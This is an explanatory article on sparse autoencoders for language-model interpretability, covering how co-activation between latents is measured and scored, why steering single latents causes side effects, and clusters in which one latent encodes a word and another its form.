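# Dependence among sparse autoencoder latents, and what it means for interpreting them one at a time

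## Sparse autoencoders and the assumption that latents can be read separately

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. These parts, called latents, are hidden units whose values are zero on most text and positive on a little of it. An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents or more. People mostly work with them one at a time. They give a latent a name such as "Arabic text", check whether it is active on a passage, or increase its value and see how the model's output changes. These methods are sound only if what a latent stands for does not depend on which other latents are active, and nothing in SAE training guarantees that.

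### What the autoencoder takes apart

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, typically hundreds or thousands of them. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one token after one layer is a residual-stream activation. This activation is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Much of what the layers add comes from neurons, the units inside each layer's MLP block (the part that processes every token on its own). *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector, so it always moves the residual stream along the same line, by an amount that depends on its activation.

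A single neuron does not always stand for one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The individual entries of the residual stream are no better as units to interpret. One could apply an invertible linear map to the whole space and undo it in the weights that come next, and the model would behave identically even though the entries had changed. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says for this reason that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Any fixed meaning in the residual stream would belong to directions.

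That is the linear representation hypothesis. In the form most SAE work assumes, an activation x is a weighted sum,

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

where each vᵢ is the direction of one feature, fᵢ ≥ 0 is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. A feature here is a property the language model itself represents. Elhage and colleagues treat the hypothesis as two claims. Linearity means that features correspond to directions. Decomposability means that one can understand each feature without knowing the values of the others. The second claim is the one that reading latents separately relies on, and the formula does not contain it.

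The superposition hypothesis adds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Features stored in nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, so one active feature looks like a faint activation of many others. If features are rare, there is little interference because few of them are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

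Superposition is only one possible reason for a polysemantic neuron. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three others, the simplest being that features are perpendicular to one another but not aligned with the neurons. Some researchers now also dispute how polysemantic neurons are. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in one open model have one main role, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that most neurons in another model have a single or dominant role, though some are genuinely polysemantic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons write rather than what triggers them, and found two unrelated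 concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. If these studies are right about neurons, SAEs are less necessary than they seemed in 2023. That would not settle how to read existing SAEs, which mostly decompose activations, such as the residual stream, in which many neurons' outputs have already been added together.

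### The encoder, the decoder and the pressure to be sparse

An SAE tries to recover the directions and strengths in the sum above from activations alone. For an activation x with n entries and an SAE with m latents, where m is usually much larger than n, it computes

z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder. Row i of the matrix E is the encoder direction eᵢ of latent i. To compute the latent's activation zᵢ, the encoder takes how far x points along eᵢ, adds an offset cᵢ, and applies the nonlinearity σ, which sets low values to zero. The second line is the decoder. Column i of D is the decoder direction dᵢ, so the reconstruction is x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, a form chosen to match the hypothesis. The direction eᵢ used to detect a latent can differ from the direction dᵢ used to reconstruct x.

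The classic training objective is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. With more latents than dimensions, infinitely many codes can make it small, and most of them have no meaningful interpretation. The second term, the L1 penalty, favours codes with low total activation. It works only if the decoder directions have a fixed length (by convention 1), since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match.

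Designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- **ReLU with L1** sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty to push weak activations down to zero as well.
- **TopK** drops the penalty, keeps the K largest activations on each token and zeroes the rest.
- **BatchTopK** spreads the same budget over a batch of tokens, so that a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.
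- **JumpReLU** learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes anything below it and lets anything above it through unchanged, while training penalises the number of active latents.

The dictionary size, or width, of an SAE is its number of latents, m. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and a lower L0 means a sparser code. Dividing L0 by m gives the average firing rate. In an SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 50, a latent is active on average on about 0.3% of tokens.

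The L1 penalty sums the activations of individual latents, and no term in L explicitly measures dependence between pairs. How often two latents fire together affects the objective only through reconstruction and total activity. TopK itself makes latents dependent. As *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) points out, once K latents are active, another can switch on only if one of them switches off.

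Bolik and colleagues also distinguish between a *feature*, which is something the language model operates on, and a *latent*, which is a unit the SAE has learned and may or may not encode a feature. Many papers call both "features", so "the SAE found a feature for X" sounds like a claim about the language model even though the evidence so far concerns only the SAE. A latent can match a feature, cover part of one, blend several correlated ones (feature hedging), or fail to activate where a more specific latent has taken over (feature absorption). Only synthetic data lets experimenters check which of these has happened, because they put the features in themselves.

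### How researchers read one latent

The usual way to interpret a latent starts with the texts that activate it most strongly. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which these texts mention Constantinople, the Eastern Roman Empire and, in French, the "empire d'Orient". They suggest the label "Byzantine Empire", but dozens of other latents are active on the same tokens. If the SAE also has a latent for medieval history, it probably fires on these passages too, and the list of texts cannot show which latent represents which part of the meaning. Labeling the latent from this list assumes that it, and not the others active with it, represents whatever the texts have in common.

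There are too many latents to read by hand, so a language model usually writes the label. It receives texts on which the latent is strongly active and texts on which it is not, and names the concept that distinguishes the first group. To score the label, a language model marks which texts in a sample contain the concept, and researchers measure how well the marks agree with the latent's activations. A vague or wrong label will score poorly. But because each latent is scored separately, the score doesn't measure how latents relate to each other. Two latents that always fire together could earn the same label and the same high score while contributing different things to the reconstruction.

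A third source of evidence is the list of tokens a latent promotes. Researchers multiply the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every possible next token, then look at which scores rise most. This calculation treats the latent's effect on the output in isolation. When the model runs, the latent's contribution passes through the remaining layers together with everything else in the residual stream, and another active latent may cancel the boost or add to it.

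Steering is the most direct check. The researcher sets latent i to some high value v, decodes, adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and lets the model carry on. Because the decoder is linear, all of this comes down to one addition:

x_new = x + (v − zᵢ)dᵢ

Setting latent i to v leaves every other latent at its old value in the edited code. If latent i usually activates with certain others, it would rarely reach v without them in ordinary text, so the model may receive a combination it has never processed before. Running the encoder again after the edit also shifts the input to each other latent j by (v − zᵢ)(eⱼ·dᵢ), which is zero only if j's encoder direction eⱼ is perpendicular to i's decoder direction dᵢ.

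These habits rest on the view that a large enough catalogue of interpretable features would completely describe the model. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* lays out this view and questions it. Such a catalogue can be complete only if each feature keeps its meaning when it occurs with others.

### Linearity and three kinds of independence

Linearity means that an individual latent contributes along one direction, and only the strength of its contribution varies. This can fail, since some features seem to need several directions, as *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argues. But even where linearity holds, it doesn't determine how latents relate to each other, because a weighted sum can have two weights that always rise and fall together.

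"Independent" can then mean at least three things.

The firing of two latents is statistically independent if the fraction of tokens on which both are active equals the product of their separate firing rates. If each fires on 0.3% of tokens, independent latents would both fire on about one token in 100,000. Co-activation scores measure how far the observed rate departs from the rate expected under independence.

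Two decoder directions are independent in angle if they are perpendicular. With more latents than dimensions, not every pair can be perpendicular, so at best the angles are close to 90 degrees.

*Intervention.* Changing one latent should change its own concept in the model's output and leave the others alone.

Two latents in a two-dimensional space are enough to show that none of the three implies the others. Suppose latents A and B each fire on 100 of 10,000 tokens. If they fired independently, we would expect both to fire on one token.

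Perpendicular decoder directions are poor evidence that two latents fire independently. Suppose A's decoder direction is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1), and they fire together on 80 tokens. The first coordinate gives A's strength regardless of B's strength, but their firing is far from independent, and anyone who labels A from its top texts will mostly be reading about B's subject. A similar arrangement arose in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, where features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions when there was room, because interference between them would do the most harm.

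Now suppose A and B are both active on exactly one token, as chance predicts, but A's direction is (1, 0) and B's is (0.6, 0.8). When B alone is active at strength 5, the activation is (3, 4), and projecting it onto A's direction gives 3 even though A is absent. A good encoder can correct for this by using the direction (1, −0.75) for A, which gives zero when only B is active and the correct strength when only A is active. A may therefore be an accurate detector with an accurate label. This correction doesn't apply to steering, because raising A by 5 still adds (5, 0) to the activation. If a later layer measures B by projecting onto B's direction, its measurement increases by 3.

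Latents A and B can pass both tests, with perpendicular directions and chance-level overlap, and still not be selective under intervention. Suppose a later layer uses the sum of their coordinates to compute how formal the next word should be. Steering either latent then changes formality, so neither is selective, even though the latents do not interact, because steering both changes formality by the sum of the two effects.

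*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports something very similar in real models. The researchers generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar that let them label each sentence for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and took activations from two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs looked good by correlational measures. Most latents were sensitive to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many latents (a classifier usually stopped improving after about ten latents). The researchers then took the latent that correlated best with each concept, set it to five times its maximum activation, and measured how the log-odds of every concept shifted at the final layer.

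Steering changed the target concept as intended, but it also changed many unrelated ones. Mueller and colleagues define selectivity as the effect on the target divided by the summed effects on all unrelated concept values. Selectivity averaged between 0.25 and 0.84 across SAE designs and both models, so the unrelated effects together were larger than the intended effect, though the target could still change more than any single unrelated value. When the researchers steered two latents at once, adding the separate effects predicted the joint effect almost perfectly (R² of 0.98 or higher), so interaction between latents does not explain the unrelated effects. Correlation in the data doesn't seem to be the cause either, because the unrelated effects were much the same when the researchers raised the correlation between two concepts in the SAE's training sentences from 0.1 to 0.9.

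The test covered only four concepts in sentences generated from a grammar, and it steered latents at five times the maximum, so the size of the spillover may not carry over to ordinary use. The gap between detecting and steering probably does carry over. Mueller and colleagues point to earlier work in which the latents that best detected a concept hardly overlapped with those that best controlled it. Top-activating texts and automatic labels are both evidence about detection. If that finding holds, even an excellent label is of little use for predicting what will happen when someone increases the latent's activation.

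## How co-activation between latents is measured

Running an SAE over a text gives a table of activations with a row for each token, a column for each latent, and zeros in most cells. To measure co-activation, researchers record whether each latent fired on each token, count the tokens on which two latents both fired, and compare that count with the count expected by chance. They carry out these steps differently, so two published "co-occurrence" figures often measure different things.

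### From activations to counts

The simplest rule counts a latent as active whenever its activation is above zero, but this can overstate co-activation by including weak activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a latent that recurs across SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Its activation is usually between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token of a text. It is active on about 30% of all tokens, but its activations on later tokens are far weaker and follow no pattern the researchers could interpret. They suspect interference from the direction that marks the first position. Under the above-zero rule, this latent would co-activate with almost every other latent in the SAE.

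Most studies therefore set a higher threshold. In late 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted a GPT-2 Small latent as active only above 1.5, to reduce noise. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, used a threshold of 1 for Gemma-2-2B. A single threshold for all latents is crude, because an activation of 1.2 may be noise for one latent and close to the maximum for another. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, gave each latent its own threshold. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, did the same, but because the SAEs were BatchTopK. In these SAEs, whether a latent fires on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch, so a latent could fire on a token in one run but not on the same token in the next. Levinson used 5 million tokens to find, for each latent, the fixed threshold at which it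 fires about as often as it did under BatchTopK.

Studies also differ in how close together two latents must fire to count as co-active. Clarke and colleagues required both to fire on the same token. Li and colleagues required only that both fire in the same block of 256 tokens, because they wanted latents that belong to the same kind of document. Winnicki and colleagues counted co-activation within sentences, then built paragraph and chapter versions of the same counts.

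Wider windows produce more overlap by chance. If a latent fired on a random 0.3% of tokens, it would fire at least once in about 54% of 256-token blocks, and two such independent latents would both fire in about 29% of blocks. Real latents tend to fire in bursts, which lowers these figures. Same-token counts are more relevant to whether a latent can be interpreted alone, because the decoder directions of latents that fire on the same token add up to a single reconstruction. Block counts mostly concern shared subject matter.

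A single matrix product, BᵀB, computes all the counts from the yes-or-no table B. Each diagonal entry is the number of times one latent fired, and every other entry is the number of times a pair fired together. A dictionary of 20,480 latents has about 210 million pairs.

### Scoring a pair

Let N be the number of tokens, n_A and n_B the number on which A and B fire, and n_AB the number on which both do. Statistical independence predicts N·p(A)p(B) = n_A·n_B/N joint firings. Four scores are in common use:

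- observed/expected ratio = N·n_AB / (n_A·n_B)
- conditional probability of A given B = n_AB / n_B
- Jaccard similarity = n_AB / (n_A + n_B − n_AB)
- phi coefficient = (N·n_AB − n_A·n_B) / √(n_A(N − n_A)·n_B(N − n_B))

Suppose that in 1,000,000 tokens, latent A fires 10,000 times and latent B fires 2,000 times. If they fired independently, we would expect them to fire together on 20 tokens. The table gives the scores for four possible counts of joint firings.

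| Joint firings | Ratio | A given B | B given A | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never together) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.0045 |
| 20 (chance) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0017 | 0 |
| 500 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 (B only with A) | 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

With 500 joint firings, the pair fires together 25 times as often as chance predicts, yet its Jaccard similarity of 0.043 looks negligible. The ratio divides the joint firings by the small number expected by chance, while the Jaccard similarity divides them by the number of times at least one of the latents fires. That second number is much larger because A usually fires without B.

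In the last row, which matters most for interpretation, B never fires without A. For example, B could represent the Byzantine Empire and A medieval history. Dependence in that direction is as strong as possible, but the Jaccard similarity is only 0.2 because A fires 8,000 times without B. Jaccard similarity can't exceed the smaller firing count divided by the larger. Phi is also limited when firing rates differ, and 0.45 is the highest value this pair could reach. A researcher who keeps only pairs with a Jaccard similarity above 0.2 will therefore drop every pair in which one latent fires more than five times as often as the other, even if the rarer one never fires without the more common one.

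Conditional probability reveals nesting because the probability of A given B can differ from that of B given A. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) measures both directions for latents in adjacent layers, over 10 million tokens. "Sufficiency" is how often the later-layer latent fires when the earlier-layer one does, and "necessity" is how often the earlier-layer latent fires when the later-layer one does. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) computes how often every other latent fires when a given latent does, rescales those rates to sum to one, and takes their entropy. The entropy is low when a few latents account for most of the co-firing and high when it is spread across many. But conditional probability doesn't correct for chance. If A fires on 30% of all tokens, it will fire on about 30% of the tokens where B fires even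 when the two are independent.

The same goes for the Jaccard similarity. Ecologists met this problem when they compared which species occur at which sites, and *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* proposes judging each value against a null model in which the two species occur independently. Even two independent latents have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.18 if each fires on 30% of tokens, which is nearly as high as the value for the perfectly nested pair in the table.

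Phi is the easiest single number to read because it is zero under independence whatever the firing rates. But it stays close to zero even when rare latents exclude each other. The two latents in the first row of the table never fire together, and their phi is only −0.0045. Levinson computed phi for all the pairs in an SAE with 20,480 latents trained on GPT-2 Large. About 76% of pairs had a slightly negative phi, the median was −0.0005, and the most strongly co-activating pairs reached about 0.13. An average latent in that SAE fires on 0.3% of tokens, and at that rate even two latents that never fire together would have a phi of about −0.003. Feature absorption produces this kind of exclusion, because the general latent doesn't fire where the specific one does. Ranking pairs by phi would therefore leave absorbed pairs among the millions of unremarkable ones near zero. The observed/expected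 ratio for such a pair would be 0, compared with 1 under independence, provided that both latents fire often enough that some overlap is expected by chance.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses normalised mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one latent fired reduces uncertainty about whether the other did. It rises both when latents tend to fire together and when they tend to exclude each other, so a high value alone doesn't show which is happening.

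### From pair scores to clusters

Clarke and colleagues studied most directly whether latents fire independently. They used SAEs of seven sizes, from 768 to 49,152 latents, for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They counted how often each pair of latents fired on the same token and compared the counts with what independence predicts from p(i)p(j), the product of the two latents' firing probabilities. The observed counts were spread more widely than predicted, with many pairs firing together much less often than expected and some more often.

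To find groups, they built a graph with latents as nodes and weighted the edge between each pair by its Jaccard similarity. They chose this measure partly so that a very frequent latent would not appear strongly tied to every latent whose tokens it covers. They therefore wanted nested latents to score low, though this is a drawback when the nesting is meaningful.

At first, almost the whole graph is connected, because so many pairs of latents overlap a little. They removed the weakest edges, using a binary search to find a cut-off at which the largest connected piece has at most 200 latents. This leaves many single latents, which they call isolated, and a smaller number of co-occurrence clusters.

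For each cluster, they then searched for texts that activate its latents and recorded only those latents' activations on each text. They applied principal component analysis (PCA) to these activations to find the few directions along which they vary most. Plotting the texts along these directions shows whether mixtures of latents correspond to some property of the text, and in some clusters, such as one for days of the week, they do.

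The cut-off keeps the clusters small enough to inspect, but it doesn't test whether any particular pair's co-activation differs from chance. An edge can disappear because the rest of the graph is dense, and the cut-off differs between SAEs, which makes their cluster counts harder to compare. Two latents can also end up in the same cluster without ever firing together, if each is strongly connected to a third.

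Calling a latent "isolated" means only that none of its edges survived the cut-off, which is a weaker claim than calling it "independent". For example, in GPT-2 Small the months of the year form a cluster without May, although the SAE has a latent that seems to stand for May. *Anatomy of Post-Training* has a similar problem because it keeps the top 1% of pairs by normalised mutual information before searching for communities. This rule would keep 1% of pairs even if every latent were independent, so the 814 clusters it produced need other evidence to support them.

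Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, linked latents in adjacent layers of Gemma-2-2B when their activation strengths across the tokens of a single prompt had a correlation above 0.9. Two latents can easily pass this threshold by accident on a short prompt, since latents that each fire only once, on the same token, have a correlation of exactly 1. But Deng and colleagues used the links only to propose groups, which they then tested by setting each group's activations to zero and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. For most prompts, only a few groups had a marked effect.

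### Co-activation and the directions of the decoder

None of these scores uses the decoder, so they measure when latents fire but not which directions they point in. Li and colleagues asked whether the two are related, and compared five scores to see which best matched the geometry. Two were the Jaccard similarity and phi. The third, the Dice score, is twice the joint count divided by the sum of the separate counts. The overlap coefficient is the joint count divided by the smaller of the separate counts. The simple matching coefficient is the share of cases in which the latents agree, including cases where neither fires.

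They passed 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, through Gemma-2-2B and a layer-12 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41. For each score, they divided the latents into groups by spectral clustering, which splits a set of items where the ties between them are weakest. They then clustered the latents again by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and measured how much the two groupings agreed beyond chance. They also trained a classifier to predict a latent's co-activation group from its decoder direction alone.

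Phi gave the best match on both tests. With phi, the agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above what shuffled labels produced, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above what random directions produced. These figures rule out coincidence, but with thousands of latents even a loose relationship would do that, so they don't mean that geometry and co-activation coincide.

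It is not settled why phi does best. The reason is probably partly that latents overlap so much by chance in 256-token blocks that a score without a correction for chance mostly reflects how frequent the latents are. The simple matching coefficient has the opposite problem on sparse data. In the worked example above, on single tokens, it is 0.988 for the independent pair and 0.992 for the nested one, because nearly all the agreement comes from tokens where neither latent fires. The result also comes from a single SAE, with block counts, and agreement with decoder geometry is only one way to judge a score. Conditional probability would still be better for studying nested latents.

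*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) combines the latents' activations and decoder directions in one measure, called effective interference. It is derived by splitting the reconstruction's energy (its average squared length) into contributions from individual latents and contributions from pairs. Suppose two latents have decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and are active at strengths 4 and 5. Their separate contributions to the reconstruction have squared lengths 16 and 25, which sum to 41, but the combined vector is (7, 4), whose squared length is 65. The difference of 24 is twice the product of the two strengths and the dot product of the directions (2 × 4 × 5 × 0.6). It would be zero if only one of the latents were active on the token or if their directions were perpendicular.

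Averaging that interaction over all tokens, without the factor of two, gives the effective interference of latents i and j:

I = ρ × π × M

Here ρ is the decoder overlap dᵢ·dⱼ, π is the fraction of tokens on which both latents fire, and M is the average product of their activations on those tokens. The total energy is the sum of the latents' separate energies plus twice the sum of I over all pairs. Costa and Tolooshams call the interference constructive when ρ is positive, because the contributions reinforce each other, and destructive when ρ is negative, because they partly cancel. The three factors also distinguish pairs with the same product, such as one that fires together often but weakly and one that fires together rarely but strongly.

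Costa and Tolooshams trained four kinds of SAE (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests its dictionaries) on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with about 40 active per token. Some versions had a tied encoder, which used the same directions as the decoder, and others had an untied encoder, which learned its own directions, as SAE encoders normally do. In the untied versions, the magnitudes of the constructive and destructive terms summed to roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction energy, and their net contribution was about 15–25%. The midpoints of these ranges imply that the constructive terms were equal to about a third of the energy and the destructive terms to about an eighth.

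So a large part of what an SAE reconstructs can't be credited to any single latent. Costa and Tolooshams warn against concluding from this that the SAE is bad. The quantity measures how energy is divided, and "constructive" and "destructive" refer only to a sign, so neither implies anything about reconstruction quality, interpretability or effects on the model's behaviour. Their tied SAEs, for example, had less net interference, but they also captured a smaller share of the activations' variance.

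Effective interference also does not measure statistical dependence. Two latents that always fire together have zero interference if their directions are perpendicular. Interference can be high between two frequent latents that fire independently if their directions are close, because π is the raw rate of joint firing, with no correction for chance. During training, the overlap between directions across the whole dictionary rose, while effective interference fell from an early peak. Costa and Tolooshams attribute this to pressure that separates the directions of latents that are active together but does not affect other pairs.

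### Where the numbers mislead

**Start-of-text tokens.** Many models place a special token at the start of every text. Nothing comes before it, so it has the same activation and fires the same latents every time. A million tokens of text cut into 128-token pieces would contain about 7,800 of these start tokens. If two latents fired on all of them, and each also fired independently on 1,000 other tokens, their Jaccard similarity would be about 0.8.

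In Gemma-2-2B, Clarke and colleagues found that co-activation on the start token was so strong that their search selected a very high cut-off, and they had to leave special tokens out of the counts. Latents firing on these tokens are hard to interpret anyway, because *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that the training data for these SAEs excluded start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) also finds extremely large activations in Gemma-2-2B when the start token is present and none when it is absent.

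Dropping the first position is often enough, but not always. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how much of the variance in a model's activations lies along a single direction. Dropping the first position lowers this share from 96.66% to 3.89% in GPT-2, but only from 98% to 91% in Llama-3.1-8B run without an added start token.

Start tokens could have distorted Costa and Tolooshams's energy results, because their training texts began with one and energy depends on squared vector length. They also used the pipeline of *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark whose evaluations mask start tokens, to measure its public SAEs. Interference was generally higher in those SAEs than in their own untied ones, so start tokens probably don't explain the results.

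**Very frequent latents.** A latent that fires on 30% of tokens overlaps with nearly every other latent, and its observed/expected ratio with any of them can't exceed about 3.3, however strongly the two are related. Clarke and colleagues found that many of the most connected latents in their graph appeared to track a token's position in the text. A common response is to remove very frequent latents. Deng and colleagues dropped those that fire on more than 1% of tokens. Winnicki and colleagues wanted to map the concepts in a biology textbook. Before counting pairs, they compared activations there with those in history and geology textbooks and filtered out latents for punctuation, formatting and other generic material.

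Removing frequent latents discards information if they carry meaning. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes pairs of frequent latents with nearly opposite decoder directions, and conjectures that they result from failed optimisation, with one latent cancelling spurious activations of the other. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, also find such pairs but disagree about their origin. When they removed the directions these latents span from the activations and trained new SAEs, fewer frequent latents appeared. This result suggests that the latents reflect something in the residual stream itself, and it gives that explanation more support than the earlier conjecture has. Removing frequent latents also removes the general latent from many nested pairs, so the remaining data can't show that the specific latent never fires without it.

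Co-activation measures can mislead when they are computed from too few tokens. Suppose two latents each fire 10 times in a million tokens, and fire together once. The expected number of joint firings by chance is 0.0001, so the ratio of observed to expected is 10,000. The Jaccard similarity is 0.053 and phi is 0.10, almost the same as for the pair in the worked example that fired together 500 times. In a dictionary of 20,480 latents that all fired this rarely, about 21,000 such pairs would occur by chance.

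It is even harder to detect that two latents avoid each other when they are rare. Levinson scanned the GPT-2 Large SAE on 35 million tokens, but used only 5 million for an SAE on the larger Gemma 2 9B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. Two latents with average firing rates would fire together by chance about 340 times in the GPT-2 scan and about 12 times in the Gemma scan. For two latents a tenth as frequent, the expected counts are 3.4 and 0.12. At an expected count of 0.12, independent latents usually have no joint firings, just like mutually exclusive ones. Levinson describes the Gemma scan as underpowered and treats its results as directional only. In the plots of Clarke and colleagues, extremely rare and possibly dead latents show up as spikes in the largest dictionaries, where expected counts are small fractions but observed counts must be whole numbers.

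The number of tokens also overstates the amount of evidence, because neighbouring tokens are not independent samples. One long document that repeats a phrase can produce hundreds of joint firings. Counting the documents in which a pair fires together is a simple way to check for this.

**Mixed corpora.** Suppose 5% of a corpus is computer code, and two latents each fire on 10% of code tokens and nowhere else. Within the code, they fire independently. A million tokens include 50,000 tokens of code, so each latent fires 5,000 times and they fire together 500 times. Across the whole corpus, only 25 joint firings would be expected by chance, so the ratio of observed to expected joint firings is 20. The Jaccard similarity is 0.053 and phi is about 0.10, again close to the scores in the worked example, even though the two latents have nothing in common except that both fire on code. In this setup,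 the ratio is one divided by the subject's share of the corpus, so it would be 100 for a subject that makes up 1% of the text.

Seeing one latent fire does make the other more likely, but only because both fire on code. All five of the scores that Li and colleagues compared picked out a group of latents for code and mathematics, and a mixture of document types would produce such a group even if its members had no finer relationship. To check for a finer relationship, a researcher can compute the expected count within each type of document and add up the results. In the example, the total is 500, which equals the observed count, so no dependence remains after the correction. The correction is only as good as the categories. If the two latents fired only in Python, and Python were half of the code, they would still fire together twice as often as expected within code.

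## What latents that fire together encode

Two latents can fire together merely because both occur in the same kind of text, as the two code latents did. When Li and colleagues used their block counts to divide the latents of Gemma-2-2B into two groups, they got one for code and mathematics and one for English. Dividing them into three groups mainly split the English group into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

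Clarke and colleagues found finer structure in same-token counts, sorting many of their co-occurrence clusters into two types. In *composition*, several latents jointly encode a meaning that none of them carries alone. In *ambiguity*, a word has several possible meanings, each with its own latent, and more than one of these latents fires when the text doesn't make clear which meaning is intended.

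### Above and below chance

Clarke and colleagues found that co-activation varied widely across pairs of latents, with many pairs firing together less often than chance and some more often. They found this in both the ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 Small and the JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, so it isn't peculiar to one model or one SAE design.

The surplus partly accounts for the deficit. In the larger GPT-2 Small SAEs, about 30 latents fire on each token. If exactly 30 fired every time, each token would have 435 co-active pairs (30 × 29 ÷ 2), whichever latents they were. Independence predicts nearly the same number, about 450 on average. So if some pairs fire together much more often than chance, others must fire together less often than chance.

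A latent for "Monday" and a latent for "Tuesday" should never fire on the same token, because no token names both days, yet they are clearly related. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that strong mutual exclusion can be a sign that latents divide up a single scale. They took the top three latents for each of three concepts (colours, weekdays and temperature) in Llama-3.1-8B and compared five ways of scoring pairs. Conditional co-activation and a statistical model that counts both attraction and exclusion separated the concepts most cleanly, while the similarity of decoder directions failed to separate them. The test covered only nine latents, but it suggests that a search for pairs that fire together will miss some latents that jointly encode one thing.

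Clarke and colleagues searched for pairs of latents that fire together. Most latents ended up isolated, and a minority formed clusters. The clusters are more interesting because they could be checked against the text.

### A hub latent that looks like "Tuesday"

GPT-2's vocabulary has two tokens for most common words, one with the space before the word and one without it. "Friday" in the middle of a sentence is normally the token with the space. The token without the space appears at the start of a line or after an opening quotation mark.

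In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, eight latents form a cluster for the days of the week. Seven of them each fire on one day, and the eighth, latent 8838, is the hub that connects them in the graph. Its top-activating texts and the tokens it promotes make latent 8838 look like a "Tuesday" latent, almost the same as latent 14244, which actually fires on Tuesday. Someone labelling latents one at a time would probably conclude that the SAE had learned Tuesday twice.

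When Clarke and colleagues plotted the activations of the whole cluster for many texts, they noticed that latent 8838 also indicates a missing space before the name of a day, while a separate latent identifies the day. On "Friday" with a leading space, the Friday latent fires alone. Without the space, the Friday latent and latent 8838 both fire, each at roughly half the strength that the Friday latent reaches alone. The other days follow the same pattern.

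Because latent 8838 is mislabelled, a monitor that used it to find mentions of Tuesday would also flag "Friday" at the start of a line. The Friday latent is labelled correctly, but it activates only half as strongly on "Friday" without a preceding space, so a detection threshold chosen from ordinary mid-sentence text might miss those cases.

Composition may not be the only cause here. Top-activating texts show only the extreme end of a latent's range, and latent 8838 fires most strongly on Tuesday. Testing that latent on all seven day names, with and without the space, might have revealed the pattern without clustering. But there are tens of thousands of latents and many possible comparisons, so the cluster was useful because it showed which comparison to make.

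Latent 8838 is the clearest example of a misleading hub, but there are others. In the same layer, the cluster for months of the year has a hub, latent 10676, that also marks a missing space. Other clusters in that layer have hubs that separate British "-ise" from American "-ize", "-ist" from "-ism", and "German" from "Germans". In Gemma-2-2B, one latent appears to separate past from present, while two others separate "start" from "begin". Another separates "high" and "low" from forms such as "higher" and "highest". In these examples, one latent seems to encode the word and another its form.

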